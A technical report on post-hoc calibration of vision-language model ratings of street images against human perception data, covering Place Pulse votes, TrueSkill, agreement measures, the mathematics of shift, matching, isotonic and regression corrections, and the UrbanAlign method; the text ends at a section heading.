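# Calibrating vision-language model ratings to human judgements of images: what it can and cannot correct

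## How models rate images, and what it means to calibrate them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers use VLMs to rate photographs on qualities that have no physical unit, such as how safe, lively or beautiful a street looks. The only standard for such qualities is people's own ratings, and a model's ratings often differ from them. Post-hoc calibration narrows the difference without retraining the model. An analyst collects human ratings for some of the images, fits a correction that brings the model's ratings of those images closer to the human ones, and applies it to the model's ratings of the rest.

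Urban researchers want such ratings because surveys cannot cover whole cities. Dubey, Naik and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Learning the City* that New York City alone has roughly a million street blocks. In *Are Safer Looking Neighborhoods More Lively?*, De Nadai, Dragicevic and colleagues (2016) compared machine-made scores of perceived safety with mobile phone records for Rome and Milan. They found that safer-looking neighbourhoods were busier than population density, employment and distance from the centre would predict. Such findings depend on the scores tracking what people perceive.

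### From a photograph to a number

In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, Tan (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how safe a street looked in a photograph. The street is in Oakland, California, and eight townhouses went up on a vacant lot there in 2017. A program fetched the Street View image at 640 by 640 pixels and sent it to the model with a prompt asking for scores from 0 to 10 on twelve qualities, with reference points at 0, 5 and 10. Six were perceptual axes, meaning qualities that only an observer can judge: safe, lively, beautiful, wealthy, boring and depressing. An inspector could check the other six, such as greenery and pavement condition. For each quality, the model also had to name the visible evidence and state its confidence. Tan set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words, to zero. The model replied in a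 fixed format so that a program could copy the number for "safe", which is the raw score.

A model's scores can change even when the street it is rating has not. Sending the same request again moved the scores by only 0.01 points on average. But saving the image at a slightly different compression quality, which no viewer would notice, moved them by 0.52 points, and putting the twelve questions in another order moved them by 0.53. Scores for a second photograph of the same unchanged street differed from the first by 0.80 points. For comparison, two different streets in one city differed by 1.19 points on average. Scores for photographs of the Oakland street from June 2021 and January 2023 differed by 1.08 points, although the only changes were that the trees had lost their leaves and the sky had clouded over. When Tan sent the same images and prompt two months later, the new scores differed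 from the old by 0.58 points on average.

About half of the variance in scores between two photographs of the same street came from the scoring, and averaging over several question orders can remove that half. The rest came from differences between the photographs. These figures describe repeatability, which is separate from agreement with people. A model that gave every street a 7 would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Repeatability still matters for calibration because a correction takes the raw score as its input, so noise in that score carries over into the corrected one.

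### One image or two

Tan's prompt asks for a score for one image. Some studies reduce this score to a yes or no, such as safe or unsafe. The other common method is to show the model two images and ask which has more of some quality. *UrbanAlign* (2026), a method for calibrating ratings of street scenes, uses a simple version of this as a baseline. OpenAI's GPT-4o is given images of two streets and must pick, for example, the one that looks wealthier, with no option for a tie.

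Studies usually ask people to choose between two images rather than score each one. One person's 6 is another person's 8, and a rater's own standard can drift over a session, but choosing between two images doesn't require a personal scale. Dubey and colleagues cite earlier studies in which comparisons produced human rankings more efficiently and accurately than numerical scores did. However, comparisons don't show how safe a street looks in absolute terms. A street that wins every comparison may still look dangerous if the others look worse. Comparisons also produce wins and losses, while the model often returns a number from 0 to 10, so researchers have to convert one into the other before comparing them.

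### Place Pulse 2.0

Most work on street perception takes its human ratings from Place Pulse 2.0, an online game that showed visitors two Google Street View images side by side. The 110,988 images date from 2007 to 2012 and cover 56 cities in 28 countries. Visitors picked one of six questions and clicked on the image that answered it. Between May 2013 and February 2016, 81,630 volunteers made 1,169,078 comparisons, spread very unevenly over the six questions, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of held-out votes that Dubey and colleagues' best network predicted correctly after training on the other votes. This share is a useful baseline for later models.

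| "Which place looks …?" | Comparisons | Votes the trained 2016 network predicted |
|---|---|---|
| safer | 370,134 | 73.5% |
| livelier | 268,494 | 70.3% |
| more beautiful | 166,823 | 70.2% |
| wealthier | 137,688 | 65.7% |
| more depressing | 114,755 | 62.8% |
| more boring | 111,184 | 66.1% |

The volunteers came through media coverage and through Facebook advertisements aimed at English speakers interested in online games, architecture, cities, sociology or planning. Of these volunteers, 31.4% were from the United States, 22.4% from India, and about 4 to 6% each from the United Kingdom, Brazil and Canada. The project did not record age or gender because its smaller predecessor had found that neither drove people's choices. Whether the votes are reliable and representative remains a serious question. Volunteers judged the two places equal in 13.2% of comparisons.

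The questions are also vague. "Which place looks safer?" doesn't specify whether the danger is robbery or traffic, what time of day it is, or who is at risk, so each volunteer had to decide. Later datasets handle this differently. In *UrbanFeel*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators a written guide that defined safety from a pedestrian's point of view and listed cues such as street lighting, visible pavements, security cameras and the absence of litter. Two datasets can therefore both have an axis named "safe" but measure different things, and a model calibrated to one may not match the other.

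### How TrueSkill turns votes into ratings

The usual way of turning comparisons into a number for each image is TrueSkill, an algorithm that Microsoft developed to rank video game players. Each image counts as a player and each vote as a match. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, describe the procedure. Every image starts with a bell curve, whose mean μ is the current estimate of how safe it looks and whose width σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. After a vote the winner's mean goes up, the loser's goes down, and both curves get narrower. For images A and B, the size of each image's shift is

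shift = (σ² / c) × v, where c² = σ_A² + σ_B² + 2β².

Here σ is the uncertainty in the image's own rating, and β accounts for chance in a single vote. The factor v grows as the result becomes more surprising. An image's rating therefore changes more when it has few votes, and an upset changes both images' ratings more than an expected result does.

A small example uses the starting values in *UrbanAlign* (a mean of 25, a σ of 8.33 and a 10% chance of a tie) and the algorithm's customary β of 4.17. When image A beats image B, A rises to 29.4, B falls to 20.6, and σ shrinks to 7.2 for both. Then a new image, C, beats A. This is a mild upset because A was ahead, so C rises to 31.0 and A drops back to 25.0. C is now more than ten points above B, although no one has compared the two. But C's σ is still 6.9, wider than the 6-point gap between C and A, so one more vote could easily reverse their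 order.

Images in Place Pulse 2.0 often have too few comparisons for a reliable score. TrueSkill needs 24 to 36 comparisons per image for stable rankings, but Dubey and colleagues collected an average of 3.35 per image per question, so they trained their network directly on the votes. Beneduce and colleagues instead kept only the 1,530 images with at least 22 safety votes. Moreno-Vera and Poco, in *Assessing Urban Environments with Vision-Language Models*, use a simpler score. They take an image's win rate, add credit for the strength of the images it beat, subtract a penalty for the weakness of the images it lost to, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 10. A human "rating" of a street is therefore itself calculated from votes, and it depends on the method researchers choose.

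### Measuring agreement

Suppose people rate four streets 3, 4, 6 and 7, and a model rates the same streets 7, 7.5, 8.5 and 9. The model ranks every pair correctly, and its scores fall on a straight line when plotted against the human ones, but they are 3 points too high on average. Someone who gave every street a 5 without looking at the photographs would be off by only 1.5 points on average. Whether the model is good therefore depends on the measure, and studies of calibration use at least five.

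| Measure | What it computes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in which the model picks the image that people picked | How far apart the two images are, and ties, which studies often drop. Guessing gives 50%. |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance | How serious each disagreement is: a near-tie counts as much as a gross error. |
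| Pearson correlation | How closely model and human ratings follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | Level and spread: adding 3 points to every score, or halving them all, changes nothing. |
| Spearman correlation | The same for ranks; without ties, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is an image's difference in rank and n the number of images | All distances between ratings. Only the order counts. |
| Mean absolute error | Average gap between model and human rating, in points | The direction of the errors and the order of the images. |

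Kappa matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. With evenly split answers, 75% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If people call 90% of streets safe, a model that always answers "safe" is 90% accurate but has a kappa of zero.

### What calibration means here

In the four-street example, an analyst can easily correct the raw scores by doubling each one and subtracting 11, which turns 7, 7.5, 8.5 and 9 into 3, 4, 6 and 7. This rule is a post-hoc calibration, and its results are calibrated scores. The analyst finds the rule using a calibration set of images that people have rated, and should then test it on held-out images that were not used to find it. The model stays frozen. Because the correction needs only the model's outputs, it also works with commercial models whose inner workings users cannot access.

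In this report, calibration means bringing a model's ratings into line with human ratings, unless the text says otherwise. In machine learning, the word can also describe a model's confidence, which is well calibrated if the model is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%, and likewise at other levels. A model can be well calibrated in this second sense and still rate images poorly. For example, if a model picks the same street as people in 65 pairs out of 100 and reports 65% confidence each time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it disagrees with people on 35 of them.

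Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. Moreno-Vera and Poco sorted Place Pulse images into safe and not safe with CLIP and SigLIP, two models that measure how well a caption fits an image. Without any training on the task, CLIP was right 39% of the time and SigLIP 57%. Training only new output layers brought the best combination to 67%. Their full system, which also trained parts of the models that describe the images and match them to text, reached 83%. The 67% version is close to post-hoc calibration because the large models stay frozen, but its new layers use the models' internal encodings of image and text, which hold far more information than a single rating.

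### How far uncalibrated models agree with people

UrbanFeel (He et al., 2026), published at the machine learning conference ICLR, is the broadest recent test. It compared 20 models on street images from 11 cities. Two were closed commercial models, GPT-4o from May 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. The other 18 were open models from 2023 to 2025, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, LLaVA, DeepSeek-VL2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. Ten geography students provided the human answers, and ten others took the same test as a human baseline.

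The main result, that Gemini 2.5 Pro comes within 1.5 points of human accuracy, covers eleven tasks, most of which involve recognising objects, places and physical changes. The task most relevant to calibration asks for an overall verdict on a scene, such as beautiful or not beautiful. On this task, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators 67.7% of the time and GPT-4o 60.2%. Phi-4 did best with 71.0%, and random guessing gave 51.0%. The second group of students scored 66.6%, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and eight of the 20 models scored higher. A model can therefore reach human accuracy on this task without agreeing closely with the annotators, and accuracy alone cannot show whether it did so by interpreting the scene or by favouring the answer the annotators gave more often.

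Results varied more on the other subjective tasks. When asked how a street's impression had changed between two dates, the students scored 53.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30.3%, below the 35.2% expected from random guessing. Models also scored an average of 10.1 points lower than people when judging wealth. Mushkani (2025), in *Do Vision–Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, tested seven models on 100 images of Montreal. The models agreed with the twelve participants more on visible, objective properties than on subjective impressions.

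Beneduce and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from earlier that year and the small LLaVA 1.6 from 2024. They used their 1,530 well-voted Place Pulse images, split at the median TrueSkill rating into Safe and Unsafe. All four models scored between 65% and 69% on F1, which combines the share of images labelled Safe that are safe by the human ratings with the share of safe images that the model finds. Answering "Safe" every time would score about 66% on the pooled images. The models came close to doing that, with GPT-5.1 labelling 18.7% of the images Unsafe and LLaVA 5.5%, compared with 51% by the human ratings. The published rates imply a kappa of roughly 0.1 for LLaVA and 0.25 to 0.3 for the other three.

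Yet the models were responding to the images. Across the 56 cities, the share of images that a model labelled Unsafe rose with the share that people's votes marked as unsafe, with Pearson correlations from 0.60 for LLaVA to 0.71 for Qwen. The models broadly recovered which cities look less safe, but they understated the differences between them. For each 10-point increase in the human share across cities, GPT-5.1's share rose by 5.3 points and LLaVA's by 2.3. Noise in the human rates may account for some of this gap, as Beneduce and colleagues acknowledge, because it also lowers the fitted slope.

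## The mathematics of what a correction can change

Stretching the city figures from the models that Beneduce and colleagues tested would correct most of their understatement, but it would not correct the order if a model had ranked the cities wrongly. What a correction can change depends on the form of its formula and on its inputs, and an analyst can work out much of this before collecting any human ratings.

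Let x be an image's raw score, y its human rating and g(x) its calibrated score. Over a set of images, m_x and m_y are the means of the raw scores and the human ratings, s_x and s_y are their standard deviations, and r is the Pearson correlation between them. The mean squared error of the raw scores, which is the average of (y − x)², is then exactly

(m_y − m_x)² + (s_y − s_x)² + 2·s_x·s_y·(1 − r).

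The mean squared error between model and human ratings is the sum of three terms. The offset between their means contributes (m_y − m_x)², the difference in their spreads contributes (s_y − s_x)², and imperfect correlation contributes 2·s_x·s_y·(1 − r). For the four streets in the earlier example (human ratings 3, 4, 6 and 7, raw scores 7, 7.5, 8.5 and 9), the mean squared error is 9.625, of which 9 comes from the offset and 0.625 from the model's narrower spread. The third term is zero because the correlation is perfect.

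### Shifting and stretching one score

A constant shift adds the same number to every score:

g(x) = x + (m_y − m_x).

A constant shift removes the offset and leaves the rest of the error unchanged. For the four streets, it subtracts 3, and the mean squared error falls from 9.625 to 0.625. This is enough if a city wants only the average perceived safety of its streets, because a shift gives the right average however poorly the model rates individual streets. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *proxymate*, a framework from Meta for correcting cheap substitutes for costly measurements, on the condition that the labelled items represent the rest. In one application at Meta, they did not. The review queue favoured flagged content, so the share of scams among the accounts that experts had reviewed was roughly ten times the estimated share among all accounts.

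The shift also has an error, because the analyst estimates it from a limited number of ratings. Suppose the gap between human rating and raw score has a standard deviation of 2 points across images. An estimate from 25 images then has a typical error of 2/√25 = 0.4 points, so correcting a true offset smaller than 0.4 points makes the scores worse on average. Darmon and colleagues derive the same threshold for estimates of a population average.

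Mean-and-spread matching gives the calibrated scores the mean and standard deviation of the human ratings:

g(x) = m_y + (s_y / s_x)·(x − m_x).

For the four streets, this rule is "double the score and subtract 11", and it leaves no error. When the correlation is imperfect, the error it causes becomes 2·s_y²·(1 − r), because the calibrated scores now have spread s_y. This error grows if the original scores were compressed, since calibration stretches the mistakes along with the scores.

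The least-squares line has one extra factor, the correlation:

g(x) = m_y + r·(s_y / s_x)·(x − m_x).

The least-squares line has a mean squared error of s_y²·(1 − r²), the smallest of any straight line. When r = 1, it is the same as mean-and-spread matching. As the correlation weakens, it pulls every score towards the human mean, and at r = 0 it gives every image the same rating.

### Why a matched distribution is no proof of accuracy

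Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the model's scores correlate with them at 0.5.

| Rule | Mean squared error | Spread of the calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Give every image the human mean | 2² = 4 | 0 |
| Mean-and-spread matching | 2·4·(1 − 0.5) = 4 | 2 |
| Least-squares line | 4·(1 − 0.25) = 3 | 1 |

Matching gives the model's scores the same average and spread as the human ratings, but at a correlation of 0.5 its squared error is no smaller than that of giving every image the human mean. This is because matching tends to place scores too far from the mean. If a street's raw score is one standard deviation above the model's average, matching places it 2 points, or one human standard deviation, above the human mean. If the relationship is linear, people rate such streets only 1 point above the mean on average, as the least-squares line predicts.

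Matching has a smaller squared error than the constant answer only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, its error is 5.6, against 4 for the constant and 3.64 for the line. Matching can also increase the error of the raw scores. If the raw scores in the example, where the correlation is 0.5, already had the right mean and a spread of 1, matching would raise their error from 3 to 4.

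Quantile matching extends the same idea to the whole shape of the distribution. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, write it as

g(x) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(x)),

where F_J(x) is the share of the model's scores at or below x, and F_H⁻¹ looks up the human rating that has the same share at or below it. If 70% of the model's scores are 8 or lower and 70% of human ratings are 6 or lower, an 8 becomes a 6. This removes curved distortions that no straight line can remove, such as a model's habit of crowding its scores near the top of the scale. When both distributions are bell curves, quantile matching and mean-and-spread matching are the same formula, so the error in the example is again 4.

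Neither kind of matching takes into account which human rating belongs to which image. An analyst could shuffle the human ratings at random among the images and get exactly the same correction, even though the correlation between model and human ratings would be close to zero. Matching histograms therefore don't show that the calibrated scores agree with human ratings of individual images.

An experiment with recorded conversations supports this. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the conversations. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the participants' own ratings, with Spearman correlations from 0.09 to 0.32. The distance between the two distributions, measured as the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one into the other, was 0.70. A mean-and-spread correction fitted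 to 32 randomly chosen conversations reduced it to 0.51. A least-squares line fitted to the same number of conversations gave a distance of 0.77, as expected, since its formula shrinks the spread when correlations are low.

The team then applied the matching correction to phone calls in which an AI system or a human agent handled a flight booking. For ratings of how well the agent did the task, the average distance between two judges' rating distributions fell from 2.31 to 0.84. The judges now used the same scale, but they picked the better call in only 38% to 65% of pairs. Always picking the shorter call would have been right in 65% of pairs.

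Other reasonable standards can rank corrections differently from squared error. Quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for numerical ratings, penalises each disagreement by its squared size. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the mean squared error expected if scores and ratings were paired at random. In the worked example it is 0 for the constant answer, 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 for the least-squares line and 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 for matching, so it ranks matching above the line even though matching has the larger squared error.

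The least-squares line gives a planner the best guess for a single street, but matched scores give a better estimate of how many streets look very unsafe. If ratings follow a bell curve, people rate about 16% of streets more than 2 points below average. Matched scores also place 16% there, though often the wrong streets, while the line places only about 2% there.

### What an increasing map leaves unchanged

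A map is strictly increasing if a higher raw score always becomes a higher calibrated score. The constant shift and mean-and-spread matching are always strictly increasing, and the least-squares line is strictly increasing whenever the correlation is positive. A strictly increasing map cannot change how well a model ranks images.

Suppose a correction applies a strictly increasing map g to each image's score x_i. For any two images i and j, x_i < x_j exactly when g(x_i) < g(x_j), and equal scores stay equal. Every image therefore keeps its rank, which depends only on how many other images score lower and how many score the same. Spearman correlation doesn't change because it uses only the ranks, and pairwise accuracy doesn't change because it depends only on which of two images scores higher.

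Darmon and colleagues prove the same for Kendall's rank correlation and for AUC, which is the probability that, for example, a randomly chosen safe street scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. They conclude that adjusting a model's scores afterwards cannot fix poor ranking and that the remedy is a different or retrained model. However, nonlinear maps such as quantile matching can raise or lower Pearson correlation.

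Subasic and colleagues observed this pattern in text ratings when they applied 17 corrections to four judges, including GPT-5, on five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5. The best corrections cut the median absolute error by about 30%. The median Spearman correlation was 0.494 both before and after calibration, even though some of the corrections could have reordered items. A fall in average error after this kind of correction is therefore not evidence that the model has become better at telling a safe-looking street from an unsafe-looking one.

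### How isotonic regression creates ties

Isotonic regression drops the assumption of a straight line. Among all maps that never reverse the order of two scores, it picks the one that minimises the squared error on the calibration set:

minimise Σ (y_i − g(x_i))², subject to g(x_i) ≤ g(x_j) whenever x_i < x_j.

Suppose five streets have raw scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and human ratings of 3, 5, 4, 7 and 6. The standard algorithm moves up through the raw scores and, where the human rating falls, averages the ratings involved. Here the 5 and 4 both become 4.5, and the 7 and 6 both become 6.5. The calibrated scores are 3, 4.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 6.5, so five distinct scores have become three.

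*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) points out that the ties arise because the constraint is "less than or equal", which allows equal values. Averaging is often the best way to satisfy this constraint, so the result is a step function. In an example in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023), the function has only ten steps, so every image receives one of ten values.

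These ties can distort a comparison of pairwise accuracy. The five streets form ten pairs, and the raw scores order eight of them correctly. After isotonic regression, the two wrong pairs are ties. Accuracy is still 80% if a tie counts as an error, but 90% if a tie earns half a point and 100% if the analyst drops ties. The correction has not put either wrong pair in the right order. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* in effect proves the same for yes-or-no labels: isotonic regression can raise AUC on the data used for the fit, but only by merging scores. A study that reports higher pairwise accuracy after isotonic regression has to state how it counted ties. Platt scaling, the usual alternative for yes-or-no labels, avoids the problem by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve, g(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(ax+b)), which is strictly increasing whenever a is positive.

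Unlike matching, isotonic regression is guaranteed not to increase the squared error on the images used for the fit. Leaving the scores unchanged is itself an order-preserving map, and isotonic regression chooses the order-preserving map with the smallest squared error. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) relies on this argument, which also holds for the least-squares line. On new images, a step function fitted to a few noisy ratings can do worse than no correction.

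Like the least-squares line, isotonic regression estimates averages, so it tends to narrow the spread of scores. In tests by Subasic and colleagues, it cut the median absolute error by 26% but left the distribution of scores 9% further from the human one than the raw scores were. Quantile matching brought the distribution 28% closer and cut the absolute error by 31%. Quantile matching's smaller error would not be expected from the worked example, but that example assumes squared errors and bell curves, while the experiment used absolute errors on a five-point scale. Finding out which method has the smaller error on a particular scale requires testing both on held-out data.

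### Reversed axes

The simplest way for a correction to change the ranking is to reverse it. A strictly decreasing map changes a Spearman correlation of −0.4 into 0.4 and, if there are no ties, a pairwise accuracy of 40% into 60%. Reversal is useful when a model's scores correlate negatively with human ratings.

The uncalibrated results in *UrbanAlign* include two perceptual axes on which reversing the model's answers might improve agreement with people. GPT-4o scored pairs of streets on several visible features, then picked a winner on each axis. It agreed with people on 38.9% of pairs for "boring" and 42.9% for "depressing", with kappas of −0.22 and −0.13. Those kappas are about what we would expect if nearly all the errors were wrong picks rather than ties, so swapping every answer would raise agreement to about 61% and 57%.

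A likely cause is the scoring scheme. The features for "boring" included activity and variety of vegetation, and a street that scores higher on those is usually the less boring one. For "depressing", the greenery score matched people's choice in only a third of pairs. But with only 83 and 87 test pairs, chance alone can move an accuracy of 50% by about 11 points in either direction. The reversal is borderline for "boring" and could be chance for "depressing", so an analyst should check the sign on other data before relying on it.

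Corrections differ in how they handle a reversed axis, where the model's ratings tend to fall as human ratings rise. If the correlation in the worked example were −0.5, the least-squares line would slope downwards and its error would still be 3. Mean-and-spread matching would keep the wrong direction, and its error would be 2·4·(1 + 0.5) = 12, three times that of the constant answer. Isotonic regression normally allows only rising steps, so it would flatten the scores towards a single value unless the analyst permitted falling ones.

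### Corrections with more than one input

A separate shift for each city can also reorder images. If c is the city, the formula is

g(x, c) = x + (m_y,c − m_x,c),

with both means taken over the rated images from that city. Suppose a model is right on average in city A but 2 points too high in city B. A street in A with a raw score of 6 keeps it, while a street in B with a raw score of 7 drops to 5, and the two change places. The invariance proof doesn't apply because the calibrated score no longer depends on the raw score alone.

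Correcting ratings by city can change how streets in different cities rank against each other, but it doesn't change the order within each city. The Spearman correlation over all cities pooled can therefore rise even though the model is no better at comparing two streets in the same city. A study that corrects by city should also report the correlation within cities, and it needs human ratings from every city it corrects.

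Regression on several outputs goes further. Instead of one score, the analyst asks the model for p scores, s_1 to s_p, for features such as greenery, upkeep and lighting, and fits

g(s) = w_0 + w_1·s_1 + … + w_p·s_p.

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages extreme values. If S is a table with one row per image and one column per feature, and the analyst has subtracted the averages from the scores and the ratings, the solution is

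w = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹Sᵀy.

Reweighting the features can correct a model that detects the right features but weighs them differently from people. Suppose street P scores 8 for greenery and 4 for upkeep, and street Q scores 5 and 6. A model that weighs the two features equally rates P higher, at 6 to 5.5. If people care four times as much about upkeep as about greenery, the right weights are 0.2 for greenery and 0.8 for upkeep, and Q rates higher, at 5.8 to 4.8. No correction of the overall score could recover these weights, because its only inputs would be the 6 and the 5.5.

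A correction with several inputs is a new supervised model, trained to predict human ratings from the VLM's outputs, so it can overfit. Suppose eight features are unrelated to the human ratings and the analyst fits unpenalised weights to 41 images. On average, the fit will still account for 8/40, or 20%, of the variance in those ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. A line fitted to one unrelated score would account for 2.5% on average. Neither fit would help predict the ratings of new images. Evidence that a correction with several inputs works must therefore come from held-out data, and if the analyst has also used the ratings to choose the features or the penalty, that choice needs a separate validation set.

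*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on texts. GPT-4o-mini answered a checklist for each text, and the researchers turned the answers into several scores. They combined these scores by ridge regression, with squares and products as extra inputs, and then applied quantile matching. They fitted both steps to 200 human-scored texts and tested them on others. To isolate the effect of the correction, they also applied it to a single overall score from the same model. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores.

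| Texts | One score, raw | One score, corrected | Several scores, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Text generated from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On both sets of essays, the richer inputs added more than the correction did. On the summaries, the effect of the last step is within the margin of error. Removing the final quantile matching lowered kappa on all four datasets, including a drop from 0.71 to 0.66 on the student essays. That fits the worked example, in which stretching the scores raised weighted kappa from 0.4 to 0.5.

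A global fit uses the same weights for every image. A local fit computes new ones for each image q:

w(q) = (SᵀWS + λI)⁻¹SᵀWy,

where W is a diagonal table that gives more weight to the calibration images most similar to q. This helps when a cue matters in one kind of street and not in another. It also uses far fewer ratings for each fit. The sampling error grows roughly with the number of inputs divided by the number of images, so with eight inputs it is about 8/400, or 2% of the noise variance, for a global fit to 400 images. For a local fit to 20 neighbours it is 8/20, or 40%. A local fit is worth this cost only if the right weights really do vary a great deal. *UrbanAlign* applies local ridge regression to pairs of streets and selects the neighbours partly by image features from CLIP, so its correction draws on information that is not in the VLM's scores.

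### What no function of the outputs can recover

However flexible the formula, it can use only what the outputs contain. Let s stand for everything the correction receives about an image, whether one score or twenty, and let μ(s) be the average human rating of all images with those same outputs. For any correction g,

average of (y − g(s))² = average of (y − μ(s))² + average of (μ(s) − g(s))².

We can prove this by splitting y − g(s) into (y − μ(s)) + (μ(s) − g(s)) and squaring the sum. The cross term averages to zero because, among images with identical outputs, μ(s) − g(s) is constant and y − μ(s) averages zero. The correction g then appears only in (μ(s) − g(s))², which is zero for the best possible choice, g = μ. The average of (y − μ(s))² stays the same for any choice of g.

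Research on classifiers uses the same split. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) defines calibration error as the loss that the best possible post-processing would remove, and refinement error as the loss that remains. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes this remaining loss as the theoretical minimum for predictions based on the given information.

Suppose a model gives two streets identical scores, but people rate one 4 and the other 8 because of a boarded-up shop that the scores do not reflect. Any formula applied to those scores must give both streets the same number. The best number is 6, which is wrong by 2 points for each street.

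A correction can change the least when the model outputs only a single word. GPT-5.1 labelled 18.7% of Beneduce and colleagues' images Unsafe, compared with 51% according to the human ratings. A fixed rule that receives only the label can keep the labels, swap them, or give every image the same label, and none of these brings the share near 51%. If the model gave a score from 0 to 10 instead, the analyst could change the share by moving the cut-off between Safe and Unsafe.

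The remaining error can be large even when a model's scores are well calibrated. *Beyond calibration* (2022) introduced a way to estimate grouping loss, which measures how much items with the same score differ in their true odds. In image and language classifiers, these differences remained substantial after recalibration, and in the image classifier ConvNeXt they were larger than the calibration error. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes recalibration, which reduces only the calibration part of the error, from more general post-training methods, which address the whole error.

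Only better inputs can lower the error floor. Asking the model about a neglected cue or adding features taken directly from the image may help. Repeated scoring reduces random noise, because averaging k independent readings divides the noise variance by k. Some of the floor comes from the human ratings, which contain random variation and disagreement that no property of the image can predict.

The table shows how each correction affects each type of error. The entries hold if there are enough representative human ratings to fit each correction well, and if isotonic regression takes its usual non-decreasing form.

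| Error in the raw scores | Constant shift | Mean-and-spread or quantile matching | Least-squares line | Isotonic regression | Regression on several outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offset:** all scores too high or too low | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| **Compressed range:** scores too close together | No effect | Restores the human spread | Rescales, but only to r times the human spread | Rescales in steps, usually to less than the human spread | Rescales, usually to less than the human spread |
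| **Reversed sign:** high scores where people give low ones | No effect | Keeps the reversal and can enlarge the error | Reverses the order | Flattens the scores towards one value | Sets the sign of each output separately |
| **Wrong weighting:** right cues, wrong importance | No effect on the order | No effect on the order, apart from possible ties | No effect on the order; shrinks scores towards the mean | Adds ties but reverses no pair | Reweights the cues; a local fit can do so differently for each kind of image |
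| **Missing cue:** nothing in the score reflects it | No effect | No effect | Cannot supply it; shrinks scores towards the mean | Cannot supply it; merges scores | Helps only if another output carries the cue |
| **Random noise:** scores vary for no visible reason | No effect | Rescales the noise along with the signal | Shrinks scores towards the mean; the order stays noisy | Merges neighbouring scores; reverses no pair | Reduces it if several outputs measure the same thing independently |
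| **Group-dependent error:** for example, one city scored too high | Removes only the average offset; a separate shift per group removes each group's own | Needs a separate fit for each group | Needs a separate fit for each group | Needs a separate fit for each group | Removes group offsets if the group is an input |

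## How UrbanAlign calibrates ratings of street scenes

*UrbanAlign*, first released in February 2026, is the most direct attempt to calibrate a VLM's ratings of street scenes, and it uses a regression on several of the model's outputs. Yecheng Zhang and colleagues ask a frozen model to score visible features of two streets, then fit weights that turn the differences between the scores into a prediction of which street people would choose. They tested the method with GPT-4o on all six perceptual axes of Place Pulse 2.0, and repeated the test with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, using the same features and pairs. Newer models have since superseded both.

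### Concept bottlenecks

The design comes from concept bottleneck models, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced. Such a model first scores an image on a list of concepts that people can understand, and bases its answer on those scores alone. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) writes this as

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns the image x into one score per concept and f turns the scores into an answer. To identify a bird, g might score wing shape and eye colour, and f would pick the species.

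The original version needs training images labelled for every concept. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid this by starting from a trained network and leaving it frozen. For a concept such as stripes, they collect images with and without stripes and find the direction in the network's internal encoding that separates the two groups. An image's position along that direction is its score for stripes, and a linear formula turns the scores for all the concepts into an answer.

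CLIP makes even the example images unnecessary. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned web images so that an image and a fitting caption get similar encodings. The encoding of the word "stripes" can therefore serve as the direction for stripes.

UrbanAlign obtains its concept scores by asking the VLM for them in words, so it needs no access to the VLM's internal encodings.

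### Naming the features

For each axis, Zhang and colleagues use the TrueSkill ratings to pick a small group of images from the top quarter and another from the bottom quarter, all with below-median uncertainty. They show the VLM both groups, with their ratings and compressed CLIP encodings, and ask it for 5 to 10 features that explain why people rated one group higher. Each feature must be visible in a street-view image, scorable from 1 to 10 and applicable in any city.

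For "wealthy", the model generated eight features: the quality of the façades, vehicles and lighting, the upkeep of the planting, the condition of the pavement and other infrastructure, how modern the buildings were, and how clean the street was. For "depressing", it generated five, including visual clutter and the presence of greenery. Human ratings influence the method before the regression starts, because they determine which images the model is given to explain.

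The model names different features on different runs, so Zhang and colleagues also tried an automatic search. The model wrote new lists in six rounds at high temperature, then changed only one or two features of the best list so far in six more rounds at lower temperature. For each axis, the search kept the list with the highest accuracy after calibration. The main experiments used the original lists.

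### Three prompts for each pair

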